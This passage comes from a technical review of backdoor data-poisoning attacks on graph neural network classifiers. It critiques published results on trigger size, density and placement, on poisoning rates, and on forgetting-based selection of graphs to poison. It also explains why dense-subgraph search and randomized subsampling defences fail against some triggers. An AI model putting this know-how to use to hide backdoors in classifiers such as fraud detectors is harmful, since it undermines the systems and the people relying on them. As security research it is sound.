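| Backdoor accuracy, before and after removal | 0.70 → 0.53 | 0.69 → 0.58 | 0.75 → 0.59 |
| ASR, before and after removal | 0.78 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.74 |

The search missed at least 87% of the triggers on every dataset. The drops in ASR are all within sampling error, but the drops in accuracy are well outside it. On Bitcoin, whose test set has equal numbers of licit and illicit transactions, an accuracy of 0.53 is statistically no better than guessing. The defence is useless in this form, but the remaining ASR does not prove that the backdoor remained fully effective, because removing a dense part of every graph damages the classifier, and some of the graphs that still receive the target label may be ordinary misclassifications.

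A low detection rate is unsurprising because ordinary host graphs contain many dense subgraphs. A 63-node graph has about 10¹³ sets of 13 nodes. If its edges were independent with a density of 0.523, roughly six million of those sets would have at least 62 edges, the average for the default trigger. The search would usually return one of these sets, or a mixture of trigger and host nodes. In the Bitcoin dataset, an average graph already has at least 12 triangles, so even a triangular trigger is one of 13 or more candidates.

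By the same estimate, a 13-node trigger would need about 72 of its 78 possible edges, a density of 0.92, to be denser than any subgraph of that size that an average Twitter host contains by chance. A complete trigger would easily exceed that density, which supports Zhang and colleagues' caution. Even a complete trigger could be hidden in COLLAB, because researchers who write a paper together are all linked as collaborators and so already form a complete subgraph.

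Increasing a trigger's size exposes it much faster than increasing its density. At a density of 0.8, the number of equally dense node sets in a random 63-node host falls from six million for 13 nodes to about 200 for 19, and to almost none for 26. The low detection rates at φ = 20% are therefore weak evidence about triggers at 40% or 50%, where the attack works best, and Zhang and colleagues did not run the search at those sizes. Clustering in real networks would raise all these counts, but the trend should be the same.

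*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) describes this trade-off for node classification, in a setting where the attacker poisons only nodes that already have the target label. Larger triggers succeed more often without a defence, but less often against the paper's defence, PRAETORIAN, which finds more of their nodes because those nodes are more strongly correlated with one another. No combination of trigger size and number of poisoned nodes gave an ASR above 18.1% against PRAETORIAN. The defence relies on correlations among trigger nodes, so its success does not imply that a search for dense subgraphs would work on whole graphs.

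To avoid detection by density, an attacker can also choose a sparse trigger. Zhang and colleagues point out that their attack still works when the trigger is sparser than the average clean graph, as in the thinning experiment with hosts of density 0.4 and 0.5. A search for dense subgraphs would not single out such a trigger by its density.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with randomized subsampling, but only against smaller triggers. This defence makes 100 copies of a test graph, keeps a random 10% of the node pairs in each copy unchanged, deletes any edges between the other pairs, and takes a majority vote over the model's labels for the copies. The developer also trains the model on subsampled graphs. On Twitter, the defence cut the ASR by 0.39 at φ = 20% and lowered backdoor accuracy by 0.02, but it cut the ASR by less than 0.01 at φ = 30%. (A separate table gives an ASR of 0.35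 with the defence at φ = 20%, which would be a cut of 0.47 from 0.82.) The majority vote may explain why protection falls so sharply. An average copy retains about 8 of the 78 node pairs in a 13-node trigger (φ = 20%) and about 17 of the 171 in a 19-node trigger (φ = 30%), and the graph receives the target label once slightly more than half of the copies do. The method has a mathematical guarantee, but with these settings it covers at most five changed pairs even when all 100 votes agree, which is enough for a three-node trigger. The protection at 13 nodes is therefore an experimental result on one dataset, and a different 13-node trigger might evade the defence.

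## The share of poisoned graphs and the cost in clean accuracy

Trigger size and density determine how much the attacker changes each poisoned graph, and the poisoning rate γ how many graphs are poisoned. Zhang and colleagues used γ = 5% on all three datasets, which meant poisoning 22 graphs in Bitcoin but 166 in COLLAB.

### From a rate to a number of graphs

Since Zhang and colleagues poison graphs from every class, only some of the labels change. The class sizes give the following expected counts.

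| At γ = 5% | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training graphs | 438 | 987 | 3,321 |
| Graphs that receive the trigger | 22 | 49 | 166 |
| Of these, graphs whose label changes | 11 | 24 | 87 |
| Share of all training labels that change | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Target label's share, before and after | 50.0% → 52.5% | 50.5% → 52.9% | 47.8% → 50.5% |

The third row depends on the draw. On Bitcoin, one draw could easily include 7 illicit transactions and another 15, so one run could have twice as many wrong labels as another with identical settings.

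Under other sampling rules, the same percentage changes a different number of labels. If the attacker took 5% of the Twitter training set from fake users only, the labels of all 49 graphs would change. Under the rule in *BadImplant*, which takes 5% of each class except the target, the attacker would edit and relabel only 24 graphs. Success rates at "5%" are therefore comparable between papers only if they use the same sampling rule.

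Graphs that already have the target label probably teach the model less about the trigger, because the model can predict the label from their ordinary structure. Evidence for this comes from clean-label attacks, which insert triggers only into target-class examples and leave every label correct. Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, compared such attacks with ordinary relabelling on two image datasets of 50,000 training images each. Relabelling reached a 100% success rate with 300 poisoned images, while the clean-label attack remained weak on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, even with 850. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification*, report that clean-label attacks also tend to be less effective than relabelling on graphs, because the ordinary structure of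 target-class graphs overshadows the trigger.

An attacker who poisoned no graphs from the target class might therefore match Zhang and colleagues' results with little more than half as many edited graphs. Comparing 24 poisoned fake users with the default mixture of 49 graphs would test this.

### What more poisoned graphs buy

Zhang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate and kept all other settings at their defaults. The ASR rose with the poisoning rate, as it did with trigger size and density. They plot the ASR values in a chart but describe only the direction of the change in the text, so the text does not establish whether the gains shrink as the poisoning rate increases.

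Khan and colleagues give exact figures for their attack with three attached triggers, using a GCN on the CIFAR-10 image graphs. Their poisoning rate is per trigger, so the table also lists the approximate total, calculated from ten equal classes and 45,000 training graphs.

| Stated rate | Poisoned graphs, all triggers | Compared with the training set | Lowest of the three ASRs | Clean accuracy drop (points) |
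|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,215 | 2.7% | 99.71% | 0.52 |
| 2% | 2,430 | 5.4% | 99.80% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 6,075 | 13.5% | 99.89% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 12,150 | 27% | 99.93% | 1.39 |
| 15% | 18,225 | 40.5% | 99.93% | 2.66 |
| 20% | 24,300 | 54% | 99.95% | 4.53 |
| 30% | 36,450 | 81% | 100% | 11.33 |

Raising the share of poisoned graphs from 1% to 30% increases attack success by at most 0.3 points and lowers clean accuracy by nearly 11 points. With 10,000 test graphs, the accuracy drops at shares up to 5% are within sampling error, the drop at 10% is borderline, and the drops at higher shares are clearly real. An attacker with these triggers therefore has no reason to poison more than 1% or 2% of the graphs.

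The sweep's lowest poisoning rate, 1%, is too high to show how attack success rises with the number of poisoned graphs. At that rate, each trigger already appears in about 405 training graphs, well over twice as many as Zhang and colleagues poisoned on COLLAB. The triggers' random node features may also make them easier to learn.

Khan and colleagues' other datasets give a rough idea of what happens with fewer examples. At the default 5%, each trigger appears in about 20 training graphs on ENZYMES, where the lowest success rate is 89.0%. The corresponding figures are 160 graphs and 96.4% on Reddit-Multi-5k, 400 and 98.7% on Reddit-Multi-12k, and 2,000 and 99.9% on CIFAR-10. Success seems to rise with the number of poisoned graphs, with diminishing returns, and Khan and colleagues attribute the weaker result on ENZYMES to its small training set. But the datasets also differ in graph size,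 features and number of classes, so the number of poisoned graphs may not be the only cause.

### The cost at the default settings

The next table compares the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' clean and backdoored models on unaltered test graphs. The margins of error are calculated by treating the two accuracies as independent.

| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
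| Backdoor accuracy | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Clean accuracy drop | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 95% margin | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Test graphs | 220 | 494 | 1,660 |
| Net loss of correct classifications | 7 | 10 | 50 |

The drops on Bitcoin and Twitter are well within sampling error, and the one on COLLAB is about equal to its margin of error. Since both models classify the same test graphs, a paired comparison would be more precise. It uses only the graphs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are D of these, the net loss has a standard error of about √D, so COLLAB's net loss of 50 graphs exceeds sampling error if D is below about 650. D is probably below that for two models that are each right on at least three quarters of 1,660 graphs, so the COLLAB loss is probably real for this pair of models. For the drops on Bitcoin and Twitter to exceed sampling error, D would have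 to be below about 12 and 27 respectively, which seems unlikely for two separately trained networks.

A different training run could also change the result by a percentage point or two. Zhang and colleagues list two backdoor accuracies for Twitter, 0.69 and 0.67, which imply drops of 0.02 and 0.04, but in the text they report a drop of 0.03. Rounding could explain the difference between 0.02 and 0.03, but not between 0.02 and 0.04.

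### Which graphs the model gets wrong

Accuracy changes more within the classes than it does overall. On Twitter, the share of fake users that the model classifies as genuine without any trigger rises from 19% to 28%, or by about 22 of the 245 fake users in the test set. But the model loses only about 10 correct classifications overall, so it must classify about 12 more genuine users correctly. With the lower backdoor accuracy of 0.67, that gain is only about two.

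COLLAB shows the same shift. The backdoored model wrongly assigns the target label to about 104 more graphs than the clean model does, but it makes only 50 more errors overall, so it makes about 54 fewer errors of other kinds. These counts suggest that the model has become more likely to assign the target label, whether or not it is correct, rather than less accurate in general, as Zhang and colleagues supposed.

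For a fraud detector, the second measure matters more. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy sees a drop of 0.02 on Twitter and may attribute it to chance, but almost 50% more fake users go undetected, even without using the trigger. The rise of 0.09 is slightly larger than its 95% margin of about 0.08. A validation report that gave the error rate for each class would make the attack easier to notice than overall accuracy does.

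### Possible causes of the cost

Wrong labels are the most obvious cause. A rough calculation suggests that they should do little harm on their own at a rate of 5%. Let p be the probability that a Twitter graph with certain features belongs to a genuine user. Suppose, as an unfavourable case, that the model can't see the trigger at all and so can't tell poisoned graphs from clean ones. Among training graphs with those features, the share labelled "genuine" becomes

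$$p' = (1-\gamma)\,p + \gamma$$

An ideal classifier chooses "genuine" when p′ is above 0.5. At γ = 5%, that happens when p is above 0.474, so the classifier changes its answer only for graphs with p between 0.474 and 0.5. Each changed answer lowers the expected number of correct classifications by at most 0.053. Even if a tenth of all test graphs fell in this range, accuracy would drop by no more than about half a percentage point. A GNN trained on 987 graphs is far from ideal and may memorise individual wrong labels, which could reduce accuracy further. But the direction of the effect matches the shift towards the target label.

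The altered structure is another possible cause. The poisoned graphs no longer look like natural members of either class, so the model may learn a distorted picture of a genuine user's network. Clean graphs that resemble the trigger may then receive the target label, as in the previous section's bound on clean error.

Finally, the model may use some of its limited capacity to recognise the trigger, leaving less for the original task. The following controls would separate the three causes.

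| Possible cause | Control experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Relabel the same graphs but leave their edges alone | Accuracy falls as much as under the full attack |
| Altered structure | Insert the trigger into the same graphs but keep their true labels | Accuracy falls although every label is correct |
| Limited capacity | Keep the poisoned data fixed and train wider and narrower networks, each with a clean counterpart | The drop shrinks as the network grows |

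Zhang and colleagues ran none of these controls. With drops of only two or three points, they would also have needed many repeated runs or much larger test sets to separate the causes.

Koffas and colleagues came close to running the control for labels in their image experiments, where they poisoned the same number of images with and without changing the labels. On CIFAR-10 with 850 poisoned images, 1.7% of the training set, a ResNet-9 network averaged 89.74% clean accuracy with changed labels and 89.69% with true labels, compared with 89.99% for clean models. The standard deviations were between 0.4 and 0.5 points. A smaller network, STRIPNet, went from 85.09% to 85.12% with changed labels, so there was no sign that limited capacity mattered. Neither comparison can identify what causes a loss in clean accuracy, because the attack caused no measurable loss.

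Clean-label attacks on graphs come closest to the control for structure, although they insert triggers only into the target class. *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* studies attack success in this setting. *Stealthy Yet Effective* (2025) similarly separates the effects of rare subgraph triggers from those of flipped labels, but it treats them as two sources of anomalies that help a defender detect poisoned graphs, not as causes of lost accuracy.

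Comparing different triggers at the same poisoning rate gives more direct evidence that structure matters. In *Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification via Data Augmentation and Dynamic Poisoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the training graphs in each attack, altering existing edges or features instead of inserting a subgraph. One trigger adds edges between the two most similar pairs of unconnected nodes and removes the edges between the least similar pairs. Another removes edges at random, favoring those between low-degree nodes.

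Across the four test sets, which have about 2,030 graphs in total, poisoning with the similarity trigger reduced a GCN's correct classifications by about 73, while poisoning with the edge-removal trigger did not reduce them. For GIN, the reductions were about 92 and 17. The gap between triggers is about 3.7 points for each model, plus or minus about 2.8, so the loss in clean accuracy depends on more than the poisoning rate. Wang and colleagues selected the poisoned graphs separately for each trigger, so the two attacks may not have changed exactly the same number of labels, and the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of structure.

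Some of the individual drops are negative, meaning the poisoned model did slightly better on clean graphs. The largest gain is 0.0081, or about 7 of Mutagenicity's 867 test graphs. Wang and colleagues suggest that poisoning may sometimes act as regularisation, a constraint in training that helps a model generalise. But with so few graphs involved, chance alone is enough to explain the gains.

At high rates, the model may lose accuracy mainly because it has fewer correct training examples, a simpler cause than the other three. This would happen if each poisoned graph replaced a clean one. In Khan and colleagues' sweep, replacement at a rate of 30% would leave seven of the ten classes with only a tenth of their clean graphs. Their equation adds the poisoned graphs to the clean set, but their text describes combining them with the "remaining clean data". If the text is right, the loss of clean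 examples could explain much of the 11-point drop. Wrong labels are a less likely explanation there, because a model that recognises the triggers almost perfectly can learn to ignore those labels when no trigger is present. Training once with the clean originals and once without them would show how much of the drop comes from losing them.

### Choosing which graphs to poison

An attacker can try to keep the cost low by choosing graphs that contribute more to the backdoor. Wang and colleagues choose them by counting forgetting events. A forgetting event occurs when the model gives a poisoned graph the target label after one training epoch, meaning one pass through the data, but not after the next. For poisoned graph n and R epochs, the count is

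$$F_n = \sum_{r=1}^{R-1} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_n^{\,r} = y_t \ \text{ and } \ \hat{y}_n^{\,r+1} \ne y_t\big]$$

where $\hat{y}_n^{\,r}$ is the model's output for the graph after epoch r. If the outputs over six epochs are other, target, other, target, target and other, the count is 2.

The idea comes from work on images. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that images the model frequently forgets contribute more to a backdoor than those it learns once and retains. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that about 62% of poisoned samples were never forgotten, and that removing fewer than 60% of the samples, starting with the least forgotten, barely affected attack success. Wang and colleagues found almost the same proportion, 61.8%, on the PROTEINS graphs.

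A forgetting count depends on the other poisoned graphs in the training set, so the attacker can't rank all graphs in a single run. Wang and colleagues use a loop instead:

1. Make a poisoned version of every training graph, with the trigger and the target label, and put these versions in a pool.
2. Draw a random set from the pool at the chosen poisoning rate.
3. Train a surrogate model on the clean and poisoned data, count each poisoned graph's forgetting events, and measure the ASR.
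4. Discard a fraction α of the poisoned set, starting with the graphs that have the fewest forgetting events, and replace them with random graphs from the rest of the pool.
5. Repeat for 40 rounds and keep the set that gave the highest ASR.

The image method keeps α fixed, but Wang and colleagues start it at 0.5 and adjust it after each round. On NCI1, a 10% poisoning rate means about 308 poisoned graphs, so the attacker replaces 154 of them when α is 0.5. If the ASR rises by more than 0.05, α falls by the same amount. For example, a rise of 0.10 lowers α to 0.4, and the attacker replaces 123 graphs in the next round. If the ASR changes by 0.05 or less in either direction, α increases by the size of the change. If the ASR falls by more than 0.05, the attacker returns to the previous set.

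They compared this dynamic method with the fixed one and with random selection, using the similarity trigger and a 10% poisoning rate throughout. The success rates below are percentages.

| Selection | PROTEINS: GCN, GIN | NCI1: GCN, GIN | Mutagenicity: GCN, GIN | ENZYMES: GCN, GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.6, 86.5 | 88.9, 90.7 | 89.2, 88.0 | 79.7, 78.4 |
| Fixed α | 90.2, 89.1 | 91.0, 95.1 | 94.6, 93.3 | 81.1, 82.2 |
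| Dynamic α | 94.7, 94.4 | 97.6, 97.8 | 97.4, 96.8 | 83.1, 88.1 |

Dynamic selection beats random selection by an average of 7.6 points. The gains on NCI1 and Mutagenicity, between 7 and 9 points, are well beyond sampling error for both models. The test sets for PROTEINS and ENZYMES are too small to confirm a gain. Wang and colleagues selected the graphs with a GCN, but the method transferred well to GIN, where the average gain was at least as large.

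The comparison may exaggerate the value of forgetting events for two reasons. The dynamic method keeps the best of 40 sets, and some of them will score well by luck. Wang and colleagues also do not state whether they chose the best set by its ASR on validation graphs or on the test graphs behind the reported results. Using the test graphs would inflate those results. Keeping the best of 40 random sets would be a fairer baseline.

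The pool also includes graphs that already have the target label. A model should seldom forget these, because their structure supports that label, so the loop probably replaces many of them with graphs from other classes. Part of the gain could therefore come from avoiding the target class, which an attacker can do without any training. A comparison with random selection from only the other classes would show how much forgetting events add.

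Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that their method needs fewer poisoned graphs to reach a given success rate, but they do not measure this reduction in their experiments. Their table shows higher success with the same number of poisoned graphs. They also varied the poisoning rate on NCI1 from 2% to 14%, or from about 62 graphs to 432. The edge-removal trigger had a high success rate even at 2% and then levelled off, while the similarity trigger gained more from additional graphs and overtook it at 14%. At low rates, their attacks beat some earlier attacks that poisoned 10% of graphs, but those used different triggers. To measure the reduction, they would need to repeat the sweep with the same trigger and randomly selected graphs, and find how many more graphs random selection needs for equal success.

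The trigger matters more than the selection in these results. When Wang and colleagues kept the dynamic selection but chose which edges to change at random instead of by node similarity, the ASR for the GCN on NCI1 fell from 97.6% to 77.9%, a drop of more than twice the gain from selection.

The loop also requires more access than the usual threat model allows. The attacker needs the whole training set to build the pool and train the surrogate 40 times, but someone who contributes a few dozen graphs to a crowdsourced dataset may never see the rest. It is also unclear whether the method would help with inserted subgraphs. A model might keep forgetting a graph because the host graph's own edges hide the trigger, and selecting such graphs could weaken the attack.

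## Choosing where the trigger goes from the graph's structure

After picking the graphs to poison, an attacker must choose which nodes in each graph the trigger will occupy. Zhang and colleagues choose them at random by default. An attacker can also rank the nodes by how they are connected. This requires only the graph itself, whereas the explainer used by Xu and colleagues needs a trained model.

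### Position without coordinates

Since a graph has no fixed coordinates, a node's position can only mean how it connects to the rest. Scores that rate how central a node is are called centralities, and the simplest is degree. Closeness centrality is high for a node that can reach the others in few steps. Betweenness centrality is high for a node that lies on many of the shortest paths between other nodes.

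Density describes a group of nodes instead of a single one. To find the most densely connected set of t nodes in a graph with N nodes, let xᵢ be 1 if the set includes node i and 0 otherwise, and solve

$$\max_{x \in \{0,1\}^N} x^{\mathsf T} A x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i = t$$

The product counts every edge inside the set twice. Trying every set is impractical for a 13-node trigger, so Zhang and colleagues used an optimisation method that *Binary Optimization via Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints* (2016) tested on eight web graphs. The method generally found denser sets than five others, but it is not guaranteed to find the densest one.

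The nodes with the highest degrees are not necessarily densely connected to each other. For example, if a user has several separate circles of friends, the best-connected members of different circles may have no edges between them.

### Four placements compared

Zhang and colleagues compared random placement with three alternatives: the t nodes with the highest degrees, the t with the lowest, and a densely connected set. They kept the other settings at their defaults. The last row of the table shows roughly how large a difference from random placement must be to exceed sampling error.

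| Attack success rate | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Highest degree | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Lowest degree | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Densely connected | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Difference needed | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

On Twitter, random placement does best, and the difference between any two of the four placement methods is too large to be sampling error. On Bitcoin and COLLAB, every difference is small enough to be sampling error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that random placement gives the most stable results, but the evidence for this comes from one dataset.

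Clean accuracy hardly depended on placement for Bitcoin and Twitter. On COLLAB, it fell from 0.78 for the clean model to 0.75 with random placement and 0.72 with lowest-degree placement. The 0.06 drop is well outside its margin of 0.03, but the difference between the two placements is only about equal to that margin.

Highest-degree and dense placement have a practical drawback in ego networks because they normally include the central user in the trigger. A trigger with a density of 0.8 then removes that user's links to about two contacts. Random placement includes the central user in only about one Twitter graph in five.

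### Why dense placement failed on Twitter

The rate of 0.28 equals the rate at which the backdoored model gave the target label to fake users without any trigger. This suggests that inserting the trigger into a dense region had no effect, but the no-trigger rate came from a model trained on randomly placed triggers, and the model trained with dense placement may have had a different one. Even if the two rates were comparable, a test on 245 graphs could miss a real effect of up to about 0.08.

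One possible explanation is that a dense trigger changes little in a region that is already dense. We can test this with the earlier formula for the number of changed pairs, using d for the density among the 13 chosen nodes. The table uses the default trigger density of 0.8.

| Density among the chosen nodes | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected changed pairs | 53 | 38 | 25 | 20 | 16 |
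| Expected net change in edges | +47 | +22 | 0 | −8 | −16 |

Random placement corresponds to the 0.52 column. The earlier estimate for random graphs puts the density of the densest 13 nodes in an average Twitter host at about 0.9, and clustering in real networks would probably raise it. Dense placement therefore changes 16 to 20 pairs, which is about half as many as random placement but still a sizable edit.

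The direction of the change in density may matter more than its size. Placing the trigger on random nodes creates an unusually dense group, while placing it on densely connected nodes thins out an existing dense group. The thinned group has a density of about 0.8. Many clean graphs also contain groups like this, so the model has little to associate with the target label.

On Twitter, placing the trigger on the lowest-degree nodes gave an ASR 0.27 lower than random placement, so the size of the edit cannot be the whole explanation. Nodes with few edges probably have very few among themselves, so the trigger adds more edges there than anywhere else. They also have few neighbours outside the trigger to dilute its signal. Contrast and dilution, which helped to explain the effects of trigger size and density, should therefore both have made this placement the most effective.

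There are several possible explanations. In a GNN, a node with few neighbours passes its altered features to few others. The extra edges may also give peripheral nodes an ordinary number of neighbours, making the graph look more natural. Or the edit itself may push a model away from the target label, regardless of what it has learned about the trigger. A clean model's responses to each placement would help test the last explanation, but Zhang and colleagues do not report them.

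A sparse trigger would test placement in a dense region more directly. Inserting a trigger with a density of 0.2 into a region with a density of 0.9 would remove about 55 edges. If the attack failed because the dense trigger resembled its surroundings, the sparse one should work much better in the same place.

### Why COLLAB and Bitcoin differ

Dense placement likely worked on COLLAB because its graphs link all the co-authors of a paper to one another. Average density cannot explain the result, since it is almost the same for COLLAB (0.510) and Twitter (0.523). In *A New Space for Comparing Graphs*, Shrivastava (2014) built an earlier dataset for the same task of telling three fields of physics apart. Its average clustering coefficient, which measures how often a node's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, was between 0.85 and 0.95 in the three fields, compared with 0.55 in a collection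 of Twitter ego networks (not the one Zhang and colleagues used).

Large collaborations can make a researcher's whole network nearly complete. In a complete graph, every set of 15 nodes is alike, so all four placements produce the same edit, which deletes about 21 of the 105 edges among those nodes. An average density of 0.51 could come from a mixture of nearly complete graphs and sparse ones. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025), an audit of graph datasets, supports this possibility. Its score for the structural diversity of COLLAB graphs has a low average of 0.30 and a large standard deviation of 0.20. If nearly complete graphs are the reason, placement should still matter for the sparse ones. Grouping the test graphs by density could check this.

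Dense placement may also be easier to notice on COLLAB than on Twitter. A group of 15 co-authors with a fifth of its edges missing would be unusual on COLLAB, whereas it is normal for some members of a close group on Twitter not to follow each other.

The models could also have learned different things despite their equal success rates. Random insertion had a large effect even on a clean COLLAB model, and the other placements may have had larger or smaller effects. One placement might disrupt the model more, while another might make the trigger easier to learn.

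On Bitcoin, the success rate was 0.82 with dense placement, compared with 0.45 without a trigger. Triangles are common in the host graphs, so a search for three densely connected nodes should usually return one. If the trigger were also a triangle, inserting it there would change nothing, and the success rate should stay near 0.45. Therefore, either the trigger had fewer than three edges or the search often missed the triangles. If the trigger had fewer than three edges, the model may have learned to respond to the loss of only one or two edges.

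### Ranking nodes by degree and closeness

Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attack of Graph Neural Networks Based on Subgraph Trigger*, expected central nodes to make better hosts because a GNN passes information along edges. Their attack adapts the trigger to the dataset and then ranks the host nodes with a score that combines degree and closeness:

1. Take a random 5% of the training graphs and calculate the average number of nodes and the average density of those with the target label.
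2. Generate an ER trigger from these averages.
3. Count how often each node label, such as an atom type, occurs in the sample, and draw the trigger's node labels from those frequencies.
4. Place the trigger on the highest-ranked host nodes, replacing both their labels and the edges among them, and relabel the graph.
5. In some graphs, delete a few randomly chosen trigger edges so that the triggers are not all identical.

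The experiments depart from this outline in two ways. The average target-class graph in the protein dataset DD has 355 nodes, far too many for a trigger, so Sheng and colleagues used four nodes on every dataset. They also reversed the label frequencies after finding that this worked better. If three labels have frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the sample, the trigger's nodes receive them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, respectively.

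For the ranking, let deg(i) be the degree of node i and ℓᵢⱼ its distance in steps from node j. If the graph has N nodes and the connected part that contains node i has n, the closeness score is

$$CC(i) = \frac{n-1}{N-1} \cdot \frac{n-1}{\sum_{j} \ell_{ij}}$$

The first factor lowers the score of nodes in small, separate parts of the graph. Sheng and colleagues rescale degree and closeness to the same range and combine them with a weight λ, for which they do not give a value:

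$$DCC(i) = \lambda \, \deg_{norm}(i) + (1-\lambda)\, CC_{norm}(i)$$

The example graph is a path a–b–c–d–e with two more nodes, f and g, each attached to e. In the table, each measure's lowest value is rescaled to 0 and its highest to 1, and λ is 0.5.

| Node | Degree | Sum of distances | Closeness | Rescaled degree | Rescaled closeness | DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 3 | 12 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
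| d | 2 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| c | 2 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| b | 2 | 15 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| f, g | 1 | 17 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| a | 1 | 20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A four-node trigger would occupy e, d, c and b. If λ is below about 0.27, d ranks above e, but the same four nodes rank highest for any weight.

In an ego network, closeness adds nothing to degree. Every node can reach every other through the central node in at most two steps, so node i is one step from its deg(i) neighbours and two from the rest. Its distances add up to 2(N − 1) − deg(i), and

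$$CC(i) = \frac{N-1}{2(N-1)-\deg(i)}$$

Closeness therefore ranks the nodes in the same order as degree. On the Twitter graphs, Sheng and colleagues' method would choose the same nodes as highest-degree placement, which did worse than random placement there.

### A trigger with hardly any edges

Sheng and colleagues tested the attack on two protein datasets, DD and PROTEINS-full, and on the Mutagenicity dataset of molecules. They used class 0 as the target and set the trigger's density to the average for that class. The last two rows of the table follow from the ER model.

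| | DD | Mutagenicity | PROTEINS-full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average nodes per graph | 284 | 30 | 39 |
| Different node labels | 89 | 14 | 3 |
| Average density of class 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Expected edges in a four-node trigger | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Probability of no edges | 89% | 57% | 40% |

At these densities a four-node trigger will often have no edges, and Sheng and colleagues do not mention redrawing empty triggers. An empty trigger can still delete edges among the chosen nodes, but its clearest effect is to give four nodes unusual labels. The high success rates may therefore depend mainly on node labels rather than subgraph structure. Inserting the same labels without changing any edges would test this.

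The table gives each model's highest ASR as a percentage, with the average in brackets. Sheng and colleagues do not say whether the averages are taken over separate runs or over stages of training.

| Dataset | GIN | GraphSAGE | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 97.1 (85.9) | 100 (98.6) | 100 (97.4) |
| Mutagenicity | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| PROTEINS-full | 78.6 (62.2) | 85.7 (67.2) | 87.5 (66.0) |

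Sheng and colleagues attribute the weaker results on PROTEINS-full to its denser graphs, in which the edit affects a smaller share of the edges. Node labels could also explain the results. PROTEINS-full has only three, so even the least common one may appear in many clean graphs, whereas some of DD's 89 labels are probably very rare.

The abstract describes an attack success rate (ASR) that "increases more than 75%", which most likely means that it exceeded 75%, not that it rose by 75 percentage points. The lowest peak ASR in the results is 76.79%, for a GIN on PROTEINS-full. A 75-point rise to that level would require a clean model that almost never gave the target label by mistake, which is implausible at 74% accuracy. Even on this reading, the claim holds only for peak values, since all three averages on PROTEINS-full are below 70%.

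Randomly deleting trigger edges had little effect. With a GIN, the ASR rose from 97.10% to 98.55% on DD and from 76.79% to 82.14% on PROTEINS-full, and stayed at 100% on Mutagenicity. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the triggers for DD and Mutagenicity had too few edges for the deletion to matter, so the experiment is weak evidence that the attack tolerates changes to the trigger's shape.

### Did the ranking help?

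Sheng and colleagues compared the highest-ranked nodes with random nodes and the lowest-ranked nodes. The figures match their results for a GIN on DD.

| Placement | ASR | Matching count | Accuracy on test graphs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest DCC | 97.10% | 67 of 69 | 0.361 |
| Random | 94.20% | 65 of 69 | 0.358 |
| Lowest DCC | 88.41% | 61 of 69 | 0.538 |

Ranked placement did better than random placement by two graphs, which is well within sampling error. Even the six-graph gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked nodes is uncertain, because a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten if placement made no difference.

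These success rates appear to be peak values, because 97.1% is also the maximum for DD in the previous table, where the average is 85.9%. The last column supports this. A tenth of DD is about 118 test graphs, and a model that misclassified 61 of them could classify at most 57 correctly, an accuracy of 0.48, so the accuracy of 0.538 must come from a different run or stage of training.

If the accuracies are averages, they are a better guide to the typical effect. Lower accuracy on graphs with the trigger means a stronger attack. Accuracy is almost the same for the highest-ranked and random nodes, but it is 0.18 higher for the lowest-ranked nodes, which exceeds the margin of about 0.13. The experiment gives some reason to avoid peripheral nodes, as on Twitter, but no reason to prefer central nodes to random ones.

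The count of 69 also casts doubt on the stated target class. Class 0 makes up 59% of DD, so it would have about 69 test graphs, and class 1 would have about 49. The ASR should exclude graphs from the target class, so the experiment probably used class 1 as the target. The trigger's density would then come from the wrong class, although a four-node trigger would usually have no edges at either class's density.

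### Other choices of position

In their federated benchmark, Liu and colleagues compared random trigger placement with placement by degree and by a clustering score. In their charts for graph classification, the two structural rules gave a higher ASR on GCN, but random placement did better on GAT and GraphSAGE. They report in the appendix, which covers more datasets, that the structural rules did better on most of them. Most of their default triggers are so small that the results may not apply to larger ones.

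Later attacks differ in which nodes they select. Zheng and colleagues and *GRAFT* shortlist high-degree nodes, then score them with a substitute model. On the PROTEINS graphs, *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) instead connects the three nodes with the lowest betweenness centrality. These choices are hard to compare because the attacks also use different triggers. A fair comparison would vary only the trigger's position and measure how each edit changes a clean model's output.

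## Choosing where the trigger goes with an explainer

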